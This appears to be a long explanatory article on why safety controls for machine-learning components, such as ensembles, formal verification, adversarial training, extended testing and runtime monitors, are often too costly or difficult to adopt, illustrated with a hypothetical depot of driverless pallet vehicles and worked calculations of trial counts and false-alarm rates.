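# Why safety controls for machine-learning systems are often too costly, slow or difficult to adopt, and what that does to the set of controls in use

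## What a safety control is and how engineers choose among them

A safety control is a measure that removes a cause of harm, or detects and manages the cause through design or operating practice. Examples include the guard on a circular saw and a rule against walking behind a reversing lorry. Engineers who build hazardous systems list the controls they might use, decide which they can adopt, and record the result. When part of the system relies on machine learning, they may adopt far fewer controls than they listed, because many cost too much, take too long or are too hard to build.

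A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than explicit rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians, developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the component until its answers mostly match the labels. These pictures take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a specification made of data always has gaps, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

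In a hypothetical depot, twelve driverless vehicles carry pallets between buildings at up to 25 kilometres an hour, on roads that staff and visitors also cross on foot. Each vehicle has a camera and a pedestrian detector, an ML component that finds people in the camera's images so that the vehicle can brake for them.

*Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the British Ministry of Defence's standard for its contractors, defines a hazard as an item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury, death or damage. One hazard at the depot is a vehicle moving at speed towards a person it has not detected. The person may still step back in time, so this is not yet an accident. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about. The detector may miss somebody in a dark coat at dusk, but a bug in the speed controller or a worn brake can also put a vehicle on course to hit someone.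 *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, discusses a similar case, a delivery robot on a pavement. It argues that safety is a property of the whole system because a model cannot hit anybody on its own, so nobody can establish that the vehicle is safe by studying the model alone.

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm, their causes and the possible controls. Analysts can work forwards, asking how each component might go wrong and what would follow, or backwards from an accident to the events that could have caused it. They use checklists, accident records and group sessions in which people who know the system go through it with set prompts. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), a procedure for its project teams, advises combining several techniques because no single one is likely to find enough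 of the hazards.

The results go into two documents. The hazard log is the running record of a system's hazards, their causes and the controls in place. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the argument must show, among other things, that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal standard known as ALARP. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Much of the material in the safety case comes from the hazard log, so an error in the log can end up in the argument used to justify letting the vehicles run.

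### The Adelard report of 2021

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) state most clearly that safety controls for ML systems are often impractical. The five worked at Adelard, a London consultancy that specialises in safety cases, and wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Dstl wants to apply AI to a wide range of defence problems. *Assurance of AI and autonomous systems* (2021), Dstl's short guide for the people it works with, explains how the laboratory judges and describes its confidence that a system is safe.

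Adelard's task was to produce templates, which were partly built safety arguments that an engineering team could adapt to its own autonomous system. The authors had two uses in mind, a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. They left out autonomous weapons and called even these uses "rather modest", which reflected how hard it was to justify the safety of anything built on ML. They also held two workshops in the summer of 2020, where specialists from the ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for reasons the arguments might fail.

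Bloomfield and colleagues observe that incorporating ML controls can be very expensive, time-consuming or technically difficult, "meaning only a small subset could be used". They make this point in the template for hazard analysis, where they discuss whether a team has identified every potential control. They add that some controls may conflict with others, and that only the controls a team implements will appear in the hazard log.

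The phrase "small subset" is an expert judgement, based on the experience of people who assess safety arguments for a living and who had little reason to discourage a client interested in using the technology. The paper gives no count of controls listed and controls adopted, and no example of a project in which the list shrank by a known amount.

The judgement also dates from February 2021, and the technology has since moved on. Adelard's example then of a plausible claim for current sensors was a tracking system that identifies 80% of the pedestrians visible for at least one second. Anyone planning a depot now would expect to choose from better detectors, but verifying them is still difficult. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that removing every error from an AI component is effectively impossible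 and that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence. That supports the "technically difficult" part of the 2021 sentence, but it doesn't show how many controls a project can afford.

### Seven candidates for one depot

Engineers prefer some kinds of control to others. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP08. Risk Reduction* (2021) gives project teams an order of preference: eliminate the hazard, failing that reduce the risk with engineered measures, and failing that rely on people. A footbridge over the depot's busiest road would eliminate the hazard at that spot, because people would no longer cross on the road itself.

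Removing a cause is much harder inside the ML component. In an ordinary program, an engineer who finds a faulty line can usually correct it and leave the rest alone. Retraining the detector to recognise dark coats also changes how it behaves on every other picture, and Adelard reports that nobody can predict the effects of such a change for all but the simplest models. Retraining may fix one kind of miss and introduce another.

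Design measures limit the consequences when the component is wrong. *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even in a tank with thinner walls. A more accurate pedestrian detector is like the thicker walls, because it makes fewer mistakes but does not limit the consequences of those it still makes.

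Operating measures are procedures, training, limits on use and human supervision. They come last in the ministry's order of preference because people are fallible, and they are weaker still for driverless vehicles, which have no driver to take over. Bloomfield and colleagues mention remote monitoring as a substitute, but expect it to need trained staff and to fail in some situations. A remote operator helps only if he or she notices the danger in time and can still bring the vehicle to a safe state. So with ML, the most preferred measures are hard to achieve and the least preferred are weak, and much of the risk reduction has to come from the engineered measures ranked between them.

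The depot's engineers identify seven candidate controls in their hazard analysis. A candidate control is one that has been listed before anyone has asked whether the depot can adopt it.

| Candidate control | What it would do at the depot |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several detectors examine each picture, and the vehicle brakes if enough of them report a person. |
| Second type of sensor | A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, whether or not the camera's detector recognises it. |
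| Runtime monitor | A separate, simpler check watches the detector and slows or stops the vehicle when the output looks wrong or the light is too poor. |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof establishes that the detector's answer stays the same under stated small changes to a picture. |
| More testing | Staff run the vehicles for many more hours, on a track and in simulation, to find misses and estimate how often they happen. |
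| Remote operator | A person in a control room watches the video and can stop any vehicle. |
| Speed limit | Vehicles slow to walking pace where people cross, so that a late detection still leaves room to stop. |

Two of these, formal verification and testing, differ from the rest because they do not stop a vehicle. Engineers use them to judge how far to trust the detector, and they reduce harm only when somebody acts on the results, for instance by retraining the detector or closing a road at night. Bloomfield and colleagues still include increased testing among the measures a team should weigh when arguing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the depot's list follows their approach.

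The speed limit is hard to classify. The Ministry of Defence lists reducing the required performance as a way to eliminate a hazard, but it also groups operational limitations with training and warning notices, which are to be relied on only when design cannot deal with the hazard. The classification depends largely on how the depot imposes the limit. Software that caps the motor's speed near a crossing is a design measure, while an instruction to whoever sets the day's routes is an operational one.

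### From the list to the log

Engineers start by making their list of possible controls as complete as they can. One basic test, from Bloomfield and colleagues, is whether someone has looked for controls against every identified cause. A team that works only from causes will overlook useful controls that address no particular cause, such as more reliable parts. The Ministry of Defence warns that fewer options remain as a design matures and that changes become steadily more expensive. The depot can add a laser scanner cheaply while the vehicle is still a drawing. Once twelve vehicles are in service, adding the same scanner means refitting all twelve and running a new round of tests.

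The team then asks which candidates are practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that deciding what is "reasonably practicable" involves weighing a risk against "the trouble, time and money needed to control it". By law, a team can reject a control on these grounds only if the trouble, time and money would be well out of proportion to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* says that engineering judgement and common sense may be enough to make this comparison for a practical problem in day-to-day operation, but that choices at the design stage normally need a broader analysis.

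Bloomfield and colleagues give several reasons why engineers might reject a candidate ML control. An ensemble may be too costly to verify. A design with many components may respond too slowly or add too much uncertainty. A long programme of realistic trials may yield little extra confidence for the effort, and millions of miles of real-world driving would take an impractical amount of money and time. These reasons can rule out a control even if it works, so a team may leave out an ensemble that it believes would detect more pedestrians.

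Affordable controls can still conflict with each other. At the depot, the ensemble and the runtime monitor might both need the vehicle's only on-board computer, which would have room for just one of them. A control can also conflict with a requirement unrelated to safety. More testing means recording more video of people at work, and privacy rules may limit what the depot can store. A control may also create a new hazard. If a monitor makes the vehicle brake hard at every doubtful picture, the vehicle behind could run into it. The Ministry of Defence therefore expects a team to check each measure for new hazards before adopting it.

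The candidates that remain after engineers have considered cost, time, technical difficulty and conflicts form the usable control set. Each becomes a requirement on the design or on how the depot runs, and each needs somebody to carry it out. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) calls that party the control's owner. The vehicle's manufacturer might own the laser scanner, and the site manager the speed limit.

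The last step is to record the controls in a log. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the log ends up containing the implemented controls. Under the ministry's own procedures, the team should also record the controls it rejected and its reasons. A team goes through the sequence more than once, because it may think of further controls after the vehicles enter service, or discover that one it adopted does not work and has to be removed.

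People who agree that fewer controls end up in use disagree about why. Some blame the technology, because ML controls are hard to build, verify and run in a live system. Those who take a legal view ask which costs excuse a refusal to adopt a control, since an expensive control may still be compulsory. Many engineers regard high cost as a problem they can work on, and point to controls that have become cheaper. Others blame organisations and competition, since budgets and deadlines may rule out a control before anyone reaches a technical limit. The main points in dispute are whether a smaller set of controls still protects people, whether anyone can check a claim that a control was not feasible, and what a team should do when no feasible control is left.

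## The view that the limit is technical: the cost of building and verifying controls

On the technical view, engineers give up controls mainly because of the nature of machine learning. A better manager would face the same costs, and a somewhat larger budget would cover little of them. The 2021 report by Bloomfield and colleagues gives no figures for its examples of the costly ensemble and the long trials. Figures now exist, or can be worked out with simple arithmetic, for several controls that a team applies before its vehicles first run, and they support this view better than the report did.

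### Ensembles

The depot's ensemble might have five pedestrian detectors, with the vehicle braking whenever two of them report a person. Five detectors need about five times the computation of one on every picture. They also cost about five times as much to train, unless they share parts, which makes them more likely to fail together. If the on-board computer has to run them one after another, braking is also delayed. If one detector takes 50 milliseconds, five take 250, and a vehicle moving at 25 kilometres an hour travels another 1.4 metres in the extra 200 milliseconds before it starts to brake.

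Road vehicles would need more models, because the typical design in the National Academies report has eight separate vision components for different sensors and tasks. Five models for each component would make forty.

Verification means checking that a component meets its requirements. For an ensemble, engineers have to check the voting rule as well as the members, because a vehicle that brakes when only one of five detectors votes to brake will stop for shadows, and one that waits for four votes will miss more people. Checking each member separately is sometimes enough. If three detectors vote by majority, and engineers can prove that the same two give the right answer across some range of pictures, then the vote is right across that range too. But if each detector goes wrong somewhere in the range, in a different place from the others, the vote could still be right everywhere, and to prove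 it engineers would have to analyse all three together, as one network three times the size.

The National Academies also recommend ensembles for estimating how much of a component's uncertainty comes from too little data, so a team that drops the ensemble loses that estimate as well as the extra detections. When an ensemble's members disagree about a picture, the training pictures probably did not cover that kind of case.

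### Formal verification

A neural network, the usual kind of ML component for pictures, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers set during training (the network's parameters) and adds up the results. In a very common design, it passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A proof about such a network usually concerns a single picture and a stated amount of change. For example, it might show that the network gives the same answer even if every colour value in the picture changes by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Checking every case is impossible, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with five options for each, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,000 digits.

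Verification tools calculate bounds instead. They start from the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take and work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still higher than the highest possible score for "no person", the proof is complete. Often the bounds are too loose to complete the proof, because each layer makes them looser. The tool then picks a neuron and treats two cases separately, one where its total is positive and one where it is negative. Every split can double the number of cases, so twenty splits can produce about a million.

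For networks of this design, the problem is NP-complete. An altered picture that the network gets wrong is enough to show that it breaks the property, and checking the picture is quick. Nobody has a fast general method for solving the problem, and such a method would also give a fast way to solve a huge family of other hard problems.

Any method that could quickly verify every neural network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. This kind of logic puzzle asks whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause of a formula holds, where a clause is something like "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, a neuron given the total 1 − A − B − (1 − C) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one neuron for each clause, and two for each variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, an engineer can build a network that reaches a certain output only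 if the formula has a solution. Checking whether the network can reach that output therefore solves the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks of this sort, which the contest uses to catch tools that give wrong answers.

Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, either, because the P versus NP question is still open. NP-completeness gives reason to expect that current tools will fail on some networks, but the depot's detector may not be one of them. The tools' record in practice is a better guide to whether they will work on the detector.

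In the 2026 contest, 13 tools faced 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it ranged from changing one pixel to changing the whole picture, though their inclusion does not mean that any tool settled them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of questions. The contest grew to 30 sets in 2026, but the set with the largest network dates from 2022.

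Two sets of questions come close to the depot's problem. One uses YOLO, a family of object detectors, but the proposers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and gave it images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The other tests whether a classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves, and Ladner and colleagues use a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. A depot vehicle at full speed covers that distance in less than two millionths of a second. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and the 2026 entries give little reason to revise that assessment.

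Attempts at proof can also take a lot of computing time without producing an answer. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran the winning tool on six small classifiers trained by a method meant to make proofs easier. He asked 10,000 questions about each and allowed 1,000 seconds per question. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, which took up 832 hours of computing, or nearly five weeks. Tools can also give wrong answers, so a safety team that relies on a proof has to check the tool as well. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed entry that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from the winner.

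If the depot pays for all this, it gets a set of proofs about particular pictures. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and hardly any will match a picture in the proofs. The site manager worries about rain, low sun and dark coats, and the National Academies point out that a set of simple pixel changes often cannot describe a change in the weather. Bloomfield and colleagues looked into proofs of this kind and concluded that they added limited confidence, because the tiny alterations they covered posed very little risk to an autonomous vehicle in practice. Making the proofs cheaper would not change that conclusion, because the depot would still need a tool that could prove something else.

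### Training against altered pictures

Someone can try to fool a detector by looking for the small change that does the most damage, and researchers have done this in the real world with stickers. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developers' software searches for a harmful change to each training picture, then trains the detector on the altered picture with the correct label. Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per picture takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training. Developers can use fewer steps, but the detector may then train on weaker attacks. The extra computation is needed again each time they retrain.

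The larger drawback may be lower accuracy. Kaulen's six classifiers were trained with a method closely related to adversarial training, and some differ only in how much change the developers trained them to withstand. The results below are for one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

| Change the training allowed for, per colour value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Provably correct under any such change |
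|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Requiring four times the tolerance lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 26 percentage points. These networks are small, which suits the verification tools, and larger ones do better. Even so, the National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not got much past 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark for this kind of robustness. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as an example of how the properties people want from one model can conflict.

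For a pedestrian detector, lost accuracy matters more than computing costs. If adversarial training makes the detector miss more ordinary people in ordinary light, it creates the hazard it was supposed to reduce. The operator of a fenced depot with no known enemies could reasonably refuse adversarial training even if it were free, though an airport operator might decide differently.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

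One control available to developers of general-purpose models also reduces capability, but deliberately. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after that, and whoever runs a copy can leave out any filter the developer would have added, so a control on such a model has to be built in before release.

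Moonshot used its own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws, to measure how much skill the cuts removed. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the new generation's gain over Kimi K3. Some of the lost skill was useful, because people who defend computer networks look for the same flaws as attackers. Other abilities seem to have held up, as the released model scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

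The example partly supports the technical view. Moonshot adopted the control, so the control was feasible, but it reduced the model's performance and only partly worked. Learned skills overlap, so a model that reads and writes code well can work out much about how to break it. No one can prove that the dangerous skill is gone from a model this large. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 20,000 times the size of VGGNet-16. The National Academies judged it infeasible to scale existing verification methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

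### Counting trials without a failure

If engineers cannot prove what they need to, they have to test, and a short calculation shows how much testing is required. Bensalem and colleagues use a measure from an international safety standard, the probability that the system fails on a random demand, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. At the depot, a demand could be one encounter between a vehicle and a person on the road, and a failure would be an encounter in which the detector misses the person altogether.

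Call that probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through one without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The engineers want to be able to say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. They therefore need enough trials that a detector with a failure rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

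(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The last column of the table assumes that the twelve vehicles have 100 encounters each per day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
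| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | Nearly 7 years |

A target of one in a million is reasonable here, because with 438,000 encounters a year it still allows a missed person about every two years and three months. The 3 million trials are enough only if none of them fails. A team that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4.7 million.

The formula also gives one reason why Bloomfield and colleagues thought that long simulations might add little. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes 4.6 million trials instead of 3 million, about half as many again. Computer simulation could run the trials much faster, perhaps in days on enough machines, but the result would apply to simulated people in simulated light. Someone would still need real trials to show that the simulator's images resemble the depot's closely enough.

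Two further demands raise the number of trials. The National Academies want engineers to verify performance in each scenario separately, so that good results at noon cannot hide bad ones at dusk. If the depot has twenty scenarios and sets the same target for each, it needs 60 million trials. The second demand applies to ensembles. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person one time in a million, and a team could support that figure with about 3,000 trials for each detector. But both may well struggle with the same dark coats, so the team cannot multiply the rates and has to test the pair as a single system, which again takes 3 million trials. This is probably the best explanation of why an ensemble can be too costly to verify.

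All of this evidence concerns one fixed detector. Retraining can introduce new misses, so unless the engineers can show that the new version is at least as good everywhere that matters, the old trials no longer count and testing starts again. A depot that retrained its detector twice a year without being able to show this would never finish a seven-year test. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a retrained component could also affect system-level simulation and field data. Yet the National Academies hold that systems in open environments have to keep learning about new things through fresh data and retraining.

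Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the recordings and running a new detector on the old pictures overnight, which costs very little. This is a weaker test, because the new detector would have braked at different moments and the camera would have recorded different pictures afterwards. And if the developers trained the new detector on the old failures, as they would want to, those recordings are no longer an independent test.

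### Why ordinary software is different

An aircraft engineer might object that these problems are not specific to ML. The 3/p rule holds for any system, and verifying conventional software is also slow and expensive. Bensalem and colleagues concede that traditional verification methods already struggled to scale to programs of several thousand lines. If industry found ways to pay for safe flight software, it could presumably pay for a safe pedestrian detector.

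Conventional engineers can rely on more than trial counts because they start from a written specification. One person can write "Brake if the scanner reads less than four metres", and another can check the program against it. With enough care, a team can argue that a piece of software may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues describe how safety engineers use this idea of possible perfection, but see little hope of applying it to ML because failures are too easy to find. An ML image detector also has no equivalent specification. The National Academies ask how anybody would specify, in terms of the image, that it contains a car. Without an answer, engineers can prove only the properties they can state, mostly that small pixel changes don't change the output.

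Conventional engineers can also trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and work out which tests to repeat after a change. With ML, they can trace a requirement only as far as the data. A team can label the training pictures that relate to a particular hazard, such as people in dark clothing at dusk, and confirm that the detector was right about them. But Bloomfield and colleagues think it is probably impossible to trace those pictures to any specific part of the model. Testers of ordinary programs measure how many of the program's statements their tests have exercised. Researchers have tried measuring how many neurons their tests exercise, but a neuron has no clear meaning as a statement or a variable does, so a high score may have nothing to do with safety. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing as one remedy for the lack of traceability, including new tests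 after each change, but this would again require the 3 million trials.

The reply works less well for small components with few inputs. One set of questions in the 2026 contest concerns 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs for the aircraft's positions and movements, so engineers could write down ten properties that the output should satisfy. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. Another set requires safety proofs that cover a controller's entire range of states, for tasks with two to six variables. If the depot's vehicles used a learned speed controller with a handful of inputs, the team might well get a useful proof about it. This is harder for the pedestrian detector, because its input is a whole picture and nobody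 has written down what a person looks like.

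## The view that the limit is technical: running controls in a live system

A team that cannot prove its detector reliable in advance can still check it while the vehicles are running, using the runtime monitor on the depot's list. The idea is older than machine learning. Nuclear power plants have protection systems of this kind, and most trading venues have mechanisms to prevent extreme price movements. Because a monitor can be much simpler than the component it checks, engineers can put most of their verification effort into a small piece of ordinary software.

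A monitor in a vehicle has to run on whatever computer fits on board, respond within a fraction of a second, and avoid false alarms. On the technical view, many monitors that would work in principle fail to meet one of these requirements.

### How a runtime monitor works

The simplest monitor at the depot would be a light sensor that slows the vehicle to walking pace when it is too dark for the camera. Bloomfield and colleagues call this an environment monitor because it checks the conditions around the detector. A health monitor checks the detector's internal state, such as which neurons are active, for patterns that tend to accompany mistakes. A behaviour monitor compares the detector's outputs with predefined limits. It could raise an alarm if a person ten metres ahead disappeared from the next picture, a tenth of a second later.

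An alarm has to lead to a recovery action, such as correcting the vehicle's course, slowing down, stopping until conditions improve or going back to where it started. Bloomfield and colleagues keep ML out of both the monitor and the recovery software so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A depot vehicle has an easy last resort because it can brake to a halt even if every sensor fails, but an aircraft about to land has no equivalent.

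To assess whether a monitor is feasible, Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether engineers can define a safe and useful region of operation in terms that are easier to verify than the ML component itself. They also ask whether the monitor can detect that the system is leaving this region early enough for the recovery action to work.

Defining a region is easiest when a few measurements describe it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It sets a permitted range for each of the six numbers that give the aircraft's position and attitude, and instruments other than the camera can supply these numbers. Even so, only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the dataset fell within the ranges. The researchers also wanted to exclude fog and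 rain, but the dataset had no weather data.

The depot's team could easily write down ranges for speed, light and rain. Allowing driving only in full daylight would be safe, but the vehicles would stand idle on winter afternoons. If the team also allows driving at dusk, the permitted range includes the case of the person in the dark coat, whom a light sensor cannot pick out. A behaviour monitor would have trouble too, because the detector's output "nobody there" is dangerous when wrong but correct most of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues write more generally that a monitor may fail to detect an unstable output that stays within its permitted limits. An independent measurement would help, but Dario and colleagues write that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

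### Computing power, deadlines and interference

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people who worked on critical ML systems, mainly for cars and telecommunications. It identifies 17 challenges in six groups. One group, the overhead of monitoring, covers limited resources in the device, difficulty meeting deadlines and a loss of true positives, or correct detections. "You don't have that much compute power in the car," said an engineer who tested automatic driving systems. A data centre that checks the traffic to a language model can add machines, but a car is limited to the hardware on board.

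The same engineer said that the true positive rate fell when a second check had to confirm each detection. This happens when the monitor can veto detections, because it will sometimes reject a correct detection of a person. A monitor that can only add braking never rejects detections, but it causes unnecessary stops.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems were. Recent measurements suggest that hardware is now a smaller obstacle for some monitors. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that ran 60 checks on a real vehicle during two hours of driving. Its average delay was 9.57 milliseconds, during which a depot vehicle at full speed travels about 7 centimetres. The monitor used 12.3 megabytes of memory and less than 4 watts, on a device about as long and wide as a bank card.

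Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report an even shorter time, 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, for the final step of a monitor that checks for objects missed by a laser-based detector. That figure excludes reading and summarising the detector's internal state. The summary takes less than a millisecond, but on a powerful graphics card that a depot vehicle might not have.

Monitors that run the detector again need much more computation. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss, the monitor randomly alters the most influential parts of a picture and counts how often the detector still gives the same answer. If the monitor tests twenty altered copies at 50 milliseconds each, the check takes one second unless the computer can process several copies at once. The vehicle would travel seven metres in that second.

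Some monitors are slow because they have to wait for evidence. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a monitor for software that predicts how other road users will move. The monitor adds up signs that the predictions have become unreliable and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On three sets of driving data, its detection delay was 15 to 35% shorter than that of the best earlier method of the same type, and it used a constant amount of computation per step. A faster computer would not remove the remaining delay, because the evidence arrives only as the traffic moves.

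These figures are also for single monitors, and a vehicle may need several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for spotting inputs unlike the training data, recommends monitoring an autonomous system's sensor data, context, data flow, model (including how quickly it responds) and model outputs.

The monitor must keep working when the detector fails. If they share a computer, a fault in the detector could overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time. Safety engineers call the necessary separation freedom from interference, and a safety manager told Heyn and colleagues that it requires "safe communication and memory protection". Running the monitor on a small second computer would solve much of this problem, and judging by the device in *SENTIL*, a vehicle could easily house and power one. But a second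 computer would not help if mud covered a camera that both the detector and the monitor relied on.

### Confidence scores and unknown failures

Most detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each detection. The score is not generally a probability, so 0.9 need not mean that the detector is right nine times in ten, which complicates using a low score to trigger an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that produces a confidence value c along with its answer P. Training evaluates the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the true answer. A low c brings the blend closer to the truth, which improves the result when P is wrong, and a penalty is added so that the network does not give a low c every time. The confidence value can be a useful warning sign, but the team still has to run tests to find the value below which the vehicle should slow down, and repeat them after every change to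 the model.

A low score is even less help when the detector misses somebody completely, because there may be no detection to score. Yatbaz and colleagues tested ways of spotting such misses on recordings of road traffic. Suppose someone picks two moments at random, one when the detector missed a road user and one when it did not. Random guessing would rate the moment with the miss as more suspicious half the time. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did so only 44% of the time, probably because misses were more common in crowded scenes, where at least one object was easy to recognise. The researchers' own monitor, which uses the detector's internal state over several moments, did so 70% of the time.

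Engineers also lack a model of how the ML component fails. Someone monitoring a pump knows that seals leak and bearings wear, so they can look for falling pressure or rising heat. Four of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed could see only their ML model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. If the vehicle behaved strangely, the test engineer could not tell whether the fault was in classification, planning or execution.

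The checks in *SENTIL* run with little overhead partly because people have already written down what to check. Writing that down is easy for a scanner reading but much harder for what a vision network has learned. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as an open challenge and proposes rules built from conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. So since 2023 engineers have made more progress on reducing the overhead of running checks than on deciding what to check.

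### False alarms

Suppose that a monitor checks the detector ten times a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of checks. That sounds like a good monitor, but an hour contains 36,000 checks:

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

Each vehicle would stop for nothing every 100 seconds on average. If the depot will accept one false alarm per vehicle in 100 hours, the rate per check has to be

1 / (100 × 36,000) = 1 / 3,600,000, or about 3 in 10 million.

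Even then, twelve vehicles working eight hours a day would produce roughly one unnecessary stop a day between them.

The average of 36 alarms an hour holds however the alarms are spread out, but counting each as a separate stop assumes that the checks are independent. They aren't, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. If low sun sets off the monitor for three seconds, it causes 30 alarms but only one stop. If all false alarms came in bursts like this, 36 an hour would cause little more than one stop an hour.

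Independence matters more when a team tries to reduce false stops by requiring two alarms in a row. If the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, or one false stop in about 28 hours. But if low sun caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second, and most of the improvement disappears. The vehicle also travels another 70 centimetres before the second check.

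False alarms are easier to measure than missed people. By the same 3/p rule, the team needs about 10.8 million checks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 3.6 million. Twelve vehicles could complete those checks in 25 hours of driving, whereas showing that the system misses no more than one person in a million encounters would take nearly seven years. The calculation again assumes that checks are independent, and a few days of driving in June would reveal little about how often low winter sun causes false alarms.

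The harder problem is to reduce false alarms without missing real failures. Dario and colleagues therefore measure both a monitor's safety gain, which reflects the dangerous images it rejects, and its availability cost, which reflects the safe images it rejects. Their simplest check measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any property is extreme. If the cut-off for each property excludes the most extreme 1% of training images, the check rejects between 1% and 4% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that is at least six alarms a minute.

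Yatbaz and colleagues report the trade-off for their monitor at several settings. A miss here means the detector failed to find one or more road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car.

| Moments with a miss that the monitor catches | Moments without a miss that set off a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

The test data contained 6,019 moments, 918 of them with a miss. Set to catch 95% of misses, the monitor would give about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Misses occur in 15% of all moments and 18% of those with an alarm, so an alarm adds very little information. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor only as a supplement to other evidence. The depot's roads are simpler than city traffic, and a monitor built for them might do better, but its false-alarm rate would have to be many thousands of times lower.

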